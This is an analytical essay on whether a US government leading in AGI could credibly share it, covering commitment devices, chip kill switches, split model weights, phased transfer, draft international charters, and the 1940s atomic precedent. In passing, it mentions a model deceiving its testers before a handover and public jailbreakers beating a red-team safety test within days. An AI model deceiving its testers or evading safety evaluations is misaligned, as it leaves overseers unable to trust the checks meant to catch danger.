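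Congress could also refuse to fund a joint body, or forbid the government by law to send model weights abroad. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as a source of commitment problems, alongside the lack of any authority above states. In 1946, Congress cut off the atomic cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Britain.

The promise is harder to keep if the transfer is many years away. If the government promised a transfer ten years ahead, Americans would vote in at least two presidential elections before it took place. The officials who negotiated the deal might have left office, and their successors could have been elected by attacking it.

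The project would create opponents of the transfer. Its staff would have jobs and budgets to protect, and the armed forces might have built their plans around exclusive use of the system. Companies that had contributed their models and trade secrets would not want foreign competitors on the governing board. These people would know the project best, so Congress would probably ask them whether the partners were ready for the transfer.

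Voters would have paid for the project, perhaps trillions of dollars if Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, and an opposition candidate could easily call the transfer a giveaway. A leader who fears losing office might therefore delay or break the promise, even if sharing were good for the country as a whole. Powell shows that a faction may similarly start a war that harms its own country if fighting improves its chances of staying in power.

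The same logic applies to a transfer. Suppose that sharing AGI would be worth 100 to the United States, and that keeping it would be worth 90, because doing so would provoke hostility. Whichever party is in power gets 80 percent of the benefit for its supporters, and the other party gets 20 percent. If the ruling party has a 50 percent chance of reelection if it shares AGI and a 70 percent chance if it keeps it, sharing is worth 50 to the party and keeping is worth almost 56. The party therefore keeps AGI, although this leaves the country worse off by 10.

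American democracy would help the partners in one respect. Ikenberry argues that open government makes a leading state more predictable, because other countries can follow its debates and lobby its officials. A foreign embassy would see a hostile spending bill coming months before the vote, a warning it would not get from a dictatorship.

### Four ways to renege

A leader can postpone a transfer, add conditions to it, dilute the share it promised or withdraw altogether. Withdrawal is the easiest to recognize, and partners would know at once that they had to respond. The other three let the leader say that it still intends to keep its promise.

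Delays can do nearly as much damage as a broken promise. In the worked example, the rival gets 4.6 by waiting and 4 by acting at the start, a gain of only 0.6. If the leader postponed the 40 percent share by two years, the rival's total would fall to 3.9, less than it would have got by acting at the start, even if the leader provided every year's share in full from then on.

New conditions work in a similar way. Washington might first require its partners to adopt American export rules, let American inspectors into their data centers or stop buying Chinese equipment. Each demand might look reasonable, but if the burden of complying with them together exceeded about 7 percent of the prize each year, the rival would gain nothing by waiting.

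A leader can dilute a share openly by offering 30 percent instead of 40, which would bring the rival's total down to 3.7. It can also leave the percentage alone and move the valuable work elsewhere. Suppose Canada has a vote on a council that approves new training runs, and the United States starts its next model in a separate military program. Canada would keep its vote, but the council would no longer decide anything important. Even custody of the weights loses much of its value if the leader never updates the partner's copy.

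Partners would also struggle to choose a response. Few governments would start a crisis over a six-month delay or one extra inspection. If the leader's advantage grew in the meantime, each complaint would have less influence than the one before.

### Honest delays

Even a leader that fully intended to share AGI could have good reasons to delay. A model might deceive its testers shortly before the handover, and a responsible government would want to find out why before giving other countries control of it. A partner's government might fall in a coup, or its security might be so poor that sending it the weights would amount to sending them to foreign spies.

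But a leader looking for an excuse would give the same reasons. This is a problem of private information, Fearon's other explanation for war. Foreign governments can estimate a data center's size from satellite images, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, but they would find it much harder to tell which algorithms are running inside. They would have to rely on the leader for most of what they knew about a failed safety test.

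The leader might also be unable to prove that it was telling the truth. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan was stronger than the Russians believed, but they had no reason to trust Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan. Similarly, a government that had found a model capable of breaking into foreign power grids could not publish the details to show that its worry was real.

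Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is honest, that an honest leader would need to delay 30 percent of the time, and that a dishonest one would always find a reason to delay. If the leader then announces a delay, the partner should lower its estimate from 50 percent to about 23 percent. An honest government that foresaw this might hand over a model it considered unsafe in order to keep its partners' trust.

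If the leader called a model too dangerous to share, partners could watch whether the leader stopped using it too. A government that kept running the model for its own army would look insincere. This test would not help partners judge a delay blamed on poor security, because the leader could reasonably keep using a model at home while refusing to send the weights to a country that could not protect them.

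Officials may not be sure of their own motives either. An engineer could report a real flaw in the model, and a minister who had always disliked the transfer and wanted such a flaw to be found could use the report to delay the transfer for another year.

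## Commitment devices and phased transfer

A leader that expects to be tempted to break its promise can set up a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking the promise or makes it impossible. For example, Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* notes that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because lenders avoid borrowers they cannot take to court. No court could force the United States to hand over an AGI project, so its partners would need to hold something it would be unwilling to lose.

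### Hostages

Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner's promise to keep quiet is worthless by itself. If the prisoner has a secret that would ruin him, he can confess it to the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a hostage, because the kidnapper can reveal it if the prisoner talks.

Companies use hostages too. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) argues that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments. A supplier that builds a factory for a single customer will lose most of its money if the two stop doing business. The customer may reassure the supplier by making a matching investment, which serves as a hostage and gives both companies a reason to keep the agreement.

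David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a medieval case that shows how this can fail. John Marshal, an English baron, gave King Stephen his young son as security for a truce, then broke the truce. When the king threatened to hang the boy, Marshal answered that he could make better sons, and Stephen spared the child. The arrangement failed because Marshal valued the hostage too little and Stephen was unwilling to carry out his threat.

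A hostage may also lose its value as an AGI project makes the leader stronger. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They study a narrower promise, that the United States would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but many of the same devices could back a promise to share. Suppose Washington deposited $500 billion with a neutral country and agreed to forfeit the money if it broke its promise. That sum is large today, but it might be trivial to a country whose AI had multiplied its economy several times over. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

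Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the choice of a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Patell and Guest partly agree, but point out that rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. A device that lowered rivals' fear somewhat might be enough to prevent an attack, and it might need to last only until they caught up.

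### Supplies from partners

America's partners already have leverage over it, because American companies cannot make the most advanced chips without foreign machines. According to Forethought's draft plan for an international project, partners could threaten to stop selling chips or lithography machines to the United States, or to sell them to China instead. They could also threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects and to close their markets to American AI products.

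Washington could not disable this device with a cyberattack or a court order, but could weaken it by stockpiling chips and building its own factories. It could also retaliate by withholding the California-made light sources used in the Dutch lithography machines. An embargo would cost the partners a lot of money, which is another reason they might tolerate a six-month delay.

An embargo would also work slowly. The chips already in American data centers would keep running, and a halt in deliveries of lithography machines might take a year or more to reduce the supply of new chips. A leader could therefore ignore the threat if it expected a decisive advantage within six months, but not if it expected its rivals to stay close for five years. The threat to withdraw researchers would probably lose its force first, because AGI could by definition do their work.

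### Data centers abroad

Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. The large American share would make the project more attractive to Washington, and electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. The half abroad could serve as a hostage, since the host countries could seize or destroy the chips if the leader broke its promise. Patell and Guest consider a similar arrangement promising. It is hard to decide when to return money held in escrow, because the leader could behave well until that day and then break its promise. Chips, however, can stay in a foreign data center indefinitely, because the leader can use them remotely while it keeps its word.

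How much losing the foreign sites would hurt the leader depends on the size of its lead. If the project's computing power doubled every year, losing half of it would set the leader back by about one year. A government six months ahead of its rivals would fall behind them, while one three years ahead could accept the loss. The leader could also reduce what it stands to lose by doing all its training at home and using the foreign sites only to answer customers' questions. Partners would therefore want some of the training to depend on the foreign sites.

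A sufficiently powerful leader might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest note that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on another country, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But the host would have to be willing to do so, perhaps with American forces already on the way.

### Shutdown switches

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, in case the US government tries to take over the data centers once the project has built AGI. The simplest switch cuts the electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking from outside that a data center has stopped, by measuring its power draw or perhaps by thermal imaging. But if the data center is in the United States, American soldiers could turn the power back on.

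A switch inside the chips would be harder to reverse. The design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip, and each circuit controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
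3. The authorizer signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a license.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then runs down as the chip works.

A chip with built-in licensing circuits would stop working unless it kept receiving new licenses, so nobody would have to send a shutdown signal to a hidden or disconnected machine. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Several governments could share control of the licenses by requiring a minimum number of them to sign each one. With nine governments and a minimum of six signatures, any four could shut down the project by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, any one of them could shut it down, including a government that had just taken power in a coup.

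The leader might be able to defeat this system because American companies design most of the chips. Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes a state that takes part in chip design and manufacturing. The proposed defense is to audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for secret changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers having countries develop a new design together. A leader that broke its promise could also keep computing until its licenses expired, which would take days because Petrie would make them last long enough to allow for broken communications.

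The switch also wouldn't control chips made without it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the stock of chips without such controls keeps growing in the meantime. Inspectors could find a data center with 100,000 advanced chips fairly easily, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats secret work on undeclared chips as a significant challenge. The switch would no longer constrain the leader once it had enough hidden or older chips to finish building AGI, and better algorithms would reduce the number it needs.

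Governments may not want to depend on such a switch at all, because the power to disable other countries' computers would give its holders a great deal of leverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to find that unacceptable. Shared signatures would help address this objection. The design proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would also let a group of states set the rules that a chip enforces, though the paper warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

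### Split weights

Forethought's plan would also encrypt the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and distribute parts of them among the founding members. Two-thirds of the members would have to agree to unlock the weights. A project could do something similar by splitting the encryption key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If six of nine members must agree, the project hides the key in a random curve that any six points determine, and gives each member one point. Any six members can then reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five members can learn nothing about the key.

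The partners have more than a veto, because six of the eight other members could unlock the weights without the United States and run the model in the data centers on their own territory. The United States might insist on a rule that required its consent. That rule would protect it from the others but leave them unable to use the model if the United States broke its promise.

A split key protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them unless the chips themselves prevent it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding this weakness by never putting the whole model in one place. Each participant trains and runs only a few of the model's layers. Periodically, one participant applies a random mathematical transformation to its part of the model, and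 its neighbor applies the inverse. The model still gives the same answers, but parts taken at different times no longer fit together.

In tests on two models with up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 of these changes barely affected performance. Running the model took 3 percent longer with a change every 30 seconds. An attacker who collected mismatched parts and tried to make them work together needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train the model from scratch.

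But Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. An American government with half the project's data centers would violate that assumption. Even if the method worked, that government might need only a few months to repeat most of a training run.

Splitting the weights also has to begin before anyone holds a complete copy. Under the lead-first route, the United States would already have trained its model alone. It could publicly divide the weights among nine countries and still keep a complete copy, and its partners would have no way to check that it had deleted every one. A joint project could split the weights from the first day of training.

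### Domestic law

Congress could write the transfer into law, require officials to report every missed deadline and give partner governments the right to sue. An embargo would lose its force as the United States got further ahead, but an American court could still enforce these rules against a president who no longer feared any foreign country, provided that the president still obeyed the courts. The main danger is that a later Congress could repeal them.

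Officials might also find a way around the law. Patell and Guest describe gaps in the existing rules and propose tighter congressional oversight of AI weapons and of decisions to use force. A president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders and renew that restriction after 180 days, so most members of Congress might never find out. One bill to reform war powers covered combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, so it would not apply to an attack by AI systems that ended in an afternoon. Similarly, a law on sharing that covered only "the project's models" might not apply to a model that officials trained under another program.

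### Why nobody can recall a copy

Once a partner has a usable copy of the weights, the leader cannot reliably take it back. The partner can make more copies, and no inspector can prove that none remain. The leader must therefore decide whether it trusts every later government of the partner as well as the present one. If weak security lets someone steal the weights from the partner, the stolen copy will be just as hard to recover.

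A copy of the model is valuable to the partner because it will survive a change of US president. But the leader still has its own copy and can let the partner's go out of date. The partner also needs enough computers to run the model, and if it has to rent them from American companies, the US government can still turn them off.

Access is easier for the leader to grant because it can cut off a partner that breaks the safety rules. But a country that closed its own AGI project in return for access might need years to reassemble its researchers, while the leader could end that access in an afternoon.

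### Handing over in stages

A phased transfer hands over a project in steps, each of which depends on the one before. Schelling explains the advantage with the example of two people who each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they divide the money into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each can stop if the other does.

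Irreversible steps change this reasoning. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who would both gain from cooperating, though each would rather leave the work to the other. Neither can ever reduce its cooperation. This prevents backsliding, but it also means that the players can't use the usual punishment of cooperating less and can only withhold future increases. They therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because there would be nothing left to withhold.

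In one of their examples, each player loses half the square of its own level of cooperation and gains the other's level. The best level for both is 1. If the players value each period at 80 percent of the one before, the highest level they can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises toward 0.8 but never reaches it. Close to full cooperation, one more step by both sides adds very little to their joint gain, yet each would still gain by not taking it. More patient players get closer to full cooperation. Valuing each period at 90 percent of the one before would raise the limit to 0.9.

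An AGI transfer is only partly irreversible. The leader cannot recall the weights, but its partners can still punish it by stopping chip shipments, an option the players in Lockwood and Thomas's model lack. The leader can punish a partner mainly by withholding the next model, so the leader has a reason never to finish the transfer.

Small steps can also help partners learn whom they are dealing with. In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners don't know whether they can trust each other. They generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time, and each partner quickly shows whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) tested a similar idea in the laboratory, where people played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes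 between the rounds.

Washington's good behavior over a small first step may be limited evidence of what it would do with AGI. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive government would make large sacrifices to look restrained, because a decisive advantage would be worth far more. Even sincere officials who honored the first step might lose the next election.

### A schedule of four tranches

Suppose the leader owes its partners four parts of the project, one each year, such as the weights of a model and then the methods for training the next one. Each part would be worth 10 to the leader if it withheld it. The partners send chips and other supplies every year for as long as the leader keeps to the schedule. As in the earlier example, the leader values a benefit at 90 percent of what the same benefit would be worth a year sooner.

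If the leader breaks its promise when the first tranche is due, it keeps all four tranches, which are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.3 = 34.4. It has already received this year's supplies but loses all future ones. If supplies are worth 12 a year, the future ones are worth 12 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 108, so the leader does better by keeping its promise.

Now suppose the lead has grown so much that the leader can make nearly everything it needs, and the partners' supplies are worth only 1 a year. Their future value falls to 9, and the leader stops the transfer. The table gives, for each stage, the smallest yearly value of supplies that would make continuing the transfer worthwhile for the leader.

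| Tranche now due | What the leader keeps by stopping | Supplies needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34.4 | 3.8 |
| Second | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| Third | 19.0 | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 10.0 | 1.1 |

The leader's promise becomes easier to keep as less remains to hand over. Partners should therefore want the leader to transfer the tranches faster than the partners' supplies lose value. If those supplies were worth 1 a year, the leader would withhold even the last tranche.

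A tranche that arrives on time may also mislead the leader's partners. Suppose the leader knows, but its partners do not, that supplies will be worth 12 next year and only 1 in each year after that. It will hand over the first tranche, giving up 10, to get another year of supplies worth 10.8 in today's terms, and then hand over no more.

The schedule fails in a different way if everyone expects supplies to end with the last tranche. When the fourth tranche comes due, the leader has no future supplies to lose, so it keeps the tranche. The partners foresee this, so they send no supplies in the fourth year. The leader then has nothing to lose by withholding the third tranche either. The same reasoning applies to the second and the first, so the transfer never begins.

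The partners can prevent this by making sure there is no last exchange. For example, they could keep selling chips to the leader after the fourth tranche while it kept sending them new versions of the model. The leader would then have something to lose for as long as it needed the chips.

### Choosing the triggers

Somebody has to decide when each tranche is due. Schelling recommends tying promises to things both sides can observe, and gives an example from the Marshall Plan, America's aid program for postwar Europe. In 1950 the agency that ran it announced that countries with sound policies would get more money and others less. The announcement was not very convincing, because the agency had not set baseline amounts and nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

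The same problem arises in agreements to restrict AI, because the parties have to decide when to relax the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares conditions for relaxing a cap on the computing power used to train a model. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify. Governments are more likely to accept a condition that leaves them some freedom and has worked in earlier treaties.

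Dates are the easiest triggers for transfer to check, because no committee has to interpret them, and they have plenty of precedents. But a date is no evidence that a model is safe, and one that looked sensible in 2026 could be years too late if AI progressed quickly.

A capability trigger adjusts to the speed of progress, but someone has to judge whether the project has reached AGI. Forethought would leave this to an expert committee if necessary. The leader would have most of the evidence and could argue that its system still fell short on a few tasks. The trigger would also take effect when the partners were in a weak position, since AGI might make their supplies unnecessary. Forethought's draft combines the two types of trigger. Its first arrangements would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first.

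Verified safety is the most relevant condition and probably the easiest to exploit, since a leader that wanted to delay could nearly always ask for another test. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. Safety tests can also be misleading. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

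Partners could reduce this danger by making each tranche due on a fixed day unless an independent council voted to postpone it on safety grounds. Each postponement would last only a few months unless the council renewed it. An honest leader with a dangerous model could still get a delay, but it would have to persuade people it did not appoint. Finke's own recommendation also sets a deadline, keeping the restrictions for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the restrictions by two years or end them.

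One condition Finke considers is the creation of a global AI project. Countries would restrict their own AI development until a joint project existed, and the restrictions would continue to apply to everyone outside it. This could change the leader's incentives, because the United States would have to share its project to resume frontier development, whereas under the lead-first plan it gives something up by sharing.

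The arrangement would work only if the restrictions held in the meantime. Finke assumes that governments could not shut down one another's AI work and would obey the restrictions mainly to protect their reputations. It would be easy to see whether a joint project existed, but Finke thinks it might never form, because governments may not want to create an organization more powerful than they are. And if the agreement required a particular country to join, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

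## Draft charters and what they would give each member

Several writers have drafted rules for the joint body that would take over an AGI project. Checking a draft clause by clause can show whether its rules are consistent and who would win a disputed vote, but not whether any government would sign it.

The most detailed draft is Will MacAskill's treaty, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls the proposed body "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. He included specifics so that people could criticize them, and he expects many to be wrong. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries would get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States would run everything else. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

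### Nine founders and an American majority

The founders would be the United States and eight allies, chosen because they already share secrets with Washington or help supply advanced chips. MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together
- 10 percent in reserve for all countries "in good standing"
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, to pay for successive training runs

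Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill notes that on current trends the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the organization had to raise that much and gave away the reserved tenth of its equity, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the other founders about $21 billion each on average.

The organization would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models. Member countries would need its approval for any training run of more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Inspectors would check that the model being trained was not becoming able to automate AI research. In return, members would receive profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips.

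These interim terms are due to be replaced within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. Intelsat also began with quickly agreed interim terms, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. The permanent agreements capped its share at 40 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But the AGI draft has no rule for what happens if later talks fail, and a country with 52 percent of the votes could be content to keep the interim terms indefinitely.

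### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority and major ones two-thirds. MacAskill's main proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Major decisions include which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, how to amend the treaty, and what constraints to place on the AI's values, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country.

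The table assumes that every share votes, including the reserved shares and those for sale.

| Who votes in favor | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| All founders except one of average size | 65.1% | Passes | Fails |
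| United States and the buyers of the 23% | 75% | Passes | Fails without five more founders |

The nine founders together exceed the two-thirds mark by only a third of a percentage point. If one founder of average size dissented, the others would need another 1.5 points from outside the group.

A very small founder would have no such power. If the eight allies divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent, and the rest could outvote it. It would also fall short of the 1 percent of investment a country needs for a seat on the board of governors. The Netherlands would be close to that threshold, despite its hold over the chip supply.

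Companies' shares carry no votes under the draft, so counting every share as a vote overstates the allies' power. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the organization counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The allies' only protection would be the rule requiring six founders, but the treaty text in MacAskill's appendix omits it. Under that text, the United States could then amend the treaty alone, though adding one sentence would fix this.

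The list of major decisions matters as much as the percentages. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could order one even if every other member objected, provided the run complied with a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Deployment is on the list, but a project might argue that using a new model internally to speed up its own research does not count as deployment. Enforcement of the organization's agreements is also on the list, so the United States could block any penalty against itself.

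### What China and other outsiders would get

A country outside the organization would be in good standing if it showed that it had not trained models above the threshold without permission, and if it had not attacked a member. It would then get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

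The formula would divide half of the reserved 10 percent equally among countries and the other half by population. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year in profit. China would receive about $8.9 billion, which is 0.9 percent of the profit and $6 per person. Kenya would receive about $610 million, or $11 per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive $260 million, or $26,000 per person. The formula is a cheap way to win over small states, but it offers very little to China, the country whose restraint matters most.

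China could do better by joining. MacAskill presumes Washington would not accept China as a founder, but he invites it to buy equity. He also left Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, though Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". As a member, China could buy the advanced chips that American export controls now deny it. If it bought the entire 23 percent and kept its part of the reserve, it would have about 24 percent of the equity. It would still need more than nine percentage points from other holders to block a major decision. It would also have no access to the shutdown switches and hold no part of the encrypted weights, because MacAskill gives those only to founders.

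In return, China would have to stop its own frontier training while the United States kept control of ordinary decisions. The offer might appeal to a Chinese government that saw AGI mainly as a business, or one that already expected to lose the race. A government that thought AGI could decide a war would care most about the promise to respect its sovereignty, but Washington could veto enforcement of that promise, so the offer is probably too weak to make it stop.

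Admitting more countries could also make the technology harder to contain. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing its spread might be impossible in a multinational project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The reply was that membership could be limited and subject to strict security rules, and that countries inside the project would have less reason to build rival systems. Some spread might also be good, because it would keep power from concentrating. Limited membership is hard to combine with an open invitation to the rest of the world, but MacAskill's later members would invest without ever holding the model weights.

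### A partnership without votes

Allies could also join a project without getting any formal say in it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in September 2024 and posted in July 2025. The partners would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, some European allies and, unlike in MacAskill's draft, Taiwan.

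Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, and by votes weighted by contribution. Each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that Washington would make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the other members. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

The partnership would grow in stages:

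1. The partners agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model.
3. If that works, they pay for a larger cluster and model every one to two years.
4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects by steering the best chips to the partnership. Companies that stay out can keep working, but on smaller models.
5. They offer adversaries inspections and information to show that the project is not a threat.

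Allies would get access to the models through a central service. If security were good enough, the partnership could instead send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, with international monitors to prevent copying. France, for example, could then hold a model's weights without having a vote on its training.

The allies' influence would come mainly from their right to leave. Belfield argues that Washington would have to keep most of them reasonably content, because they could withdraw their money, researchers and chip supplies. The allies would also need to know when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, which would make a secret run harder. He ranks the partnership above a purely national project on legitimacy, safety, peace, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, and below it on security and feasibility. The advantages in legitimacy,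 safety and peace depend on the allies having some influence, which would shrink as the project came to need them less.

China would get the least from this design, receiving reassurance but no equity or access. Belfield thinks admitting China would create an unacceptable risk of spying and theft. He relies on chip restrictions to keep it behind, rather than asking it to stop voluntarily.

Because no ally would have a binding say, the partnership would share a national project without internationalizing it.

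### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies that build AGI, without creating a new international body. In his most detailed example, a single American corporation has official support and its competitors face restrictions. Foreign governments, including US rivals, could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country.

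The company could issue classes of shares that earn the same profits but carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have ten and class C shares have 1,000. If the company's original owners held 1 percent of the shares, all class C, and everyone else held class A, the original owners would cast 91 percent of the votes. A Chinese fund with 20 percent of the shares would collect a fifth of the dividends but cast less than 2 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but the share structure does not guarantee this.

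The American government could still regulate the company or halt its work. Bostrom sees this as an advantage over a government-run project, because both the company and its host government would have to approve a risky step. A foreign government with a few shares would have no veto.

Bostrom defends the model as fairer than the realistic alternatives. An American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the distributions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, a modest improvement on the figure of about 0.96 for a national project that belonged equally to all Americans.

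Buying shares might make rivals less hurried, but he does not claim it would stop a race. The United States might refuse to export its best systems, so rivals would have reason to build their own even if they had invested heavily and trusted Washington to respect their property.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects objections and Bostrom's replies. Wei Dai, who says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, argues that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answers that society should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, though governments could tax enormous gains more heavily.

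Other critics doubt that governments can credibly promise to leave such a company alone. The Chinese state exerts great control over domestic firms, and even the United States might not be believed. Bostrom replies that this affects the model's chances of adoption rather than its merits, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country. But defaulting on bonds makes it harder for a government to borrow again, and a government with a decisive lead in AGI might not need foreign investors again.

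### Seizure and dilution

Bostrom's best argument for shares is that American law protects foreign shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts follow the law and give the treaty partners no remedy. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

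An example that Bostrom uses against treaties also shows the limits of property rights. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the United States seized the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth around $2 billion with interest, because they want the land back. Foreign shareholders in a seized AGI company might likewise win the value of their shares after many years, but they would have lost their votes when they needed them. Chinese investors would be especially exposed, because emergency laws let the US government freeze foreign assets.

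The allies in Belfield's plan would be even easier to expropriate, because they would help pay for computers on American soil under American guard. The founders in MacAskill's plan would have half the computers and the shared shutdown switches, but he suspects that the US would not accept the switches. In a footnote, Forethought offers a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. An ally could then punish a breach by destroying its own chips, but the American chips would keep running.

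Partners could also end up with less even if nothing is seized. MacAskill's proposal fixes each group's percentage but has no rule for a founder that cannot afford its part of the next, larger training run. In Belfield's partnership, an ally that skipped a round of investment would have a weak claim to the next model. Bostrom's corporation could issue new shares to buy its competitors, which would shrink the stake of every existing owner who did not buy more.

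### Converting a project that already leads

In MacAskill's plan, the allies form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States, while their chips and money still give them bargaining power. Joining later would cost them far more. Members may contribute in kind, so the United States could contribute its national project in exchange for its 52 percent. If that project were already worth $5 trillion, an average ally would pay about $180 billion for its 1.9 percent at the same valuation, almost nine times the $21 billion in the earlier example.

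The treaty text would also need changes. It gives the organization ownership of the work it does itself, so a separate clause would have to transfer the United States' existing models. And if the transfer happened more than five years after AGI, the deadline for replacing the interim terms would have passed before those terms took effect.

A national project could become Belfield's partnership much more easily, because Washington would keep making the decisions. It would sign access agreements and take allied money for the next cluster.

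Bostrom's model is close to how American AI companies already work, and he offers it partly as a reason not to nationalize them. After nationalization, the government would have to turn the project back into a company and sell shares in it. Foreign shareholders could receive profits while the government kept a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions. The government would also have to persuade buyers that it would not nationalize the industry again.

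## The atomic bomb, 1943 to 1946

Between 1943 and 1946, the United States promised to share its atomic bomb project with Britain and offered to hand the technology to an international body that would include the Soviet Union. It broke the promise to Britain, and the Soviet Union did not accept the offer. This is the closest any government has come to the choice a leader in AGI would face about whether to share its technology.

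### What a few cases can show

Leading powers have rarely offered to share a strategic technology while they were still ahead. Writers on AGI return to the same few cases, including the bomb, civilian reactors, satellite navigation and the space station, chosen because they resemble a transfer of AGI. Nobody has made a matching list of technologies that leaders kept to themselves without discussing whether to share them. The number of promises kept or broken in the famous cases is therefore weak evidence of how likely Washington would be to share AGI. The cases are more useful for showing how a promise fails or survives: who knew about it, who stood to lose by it, and at which step talks stalled.

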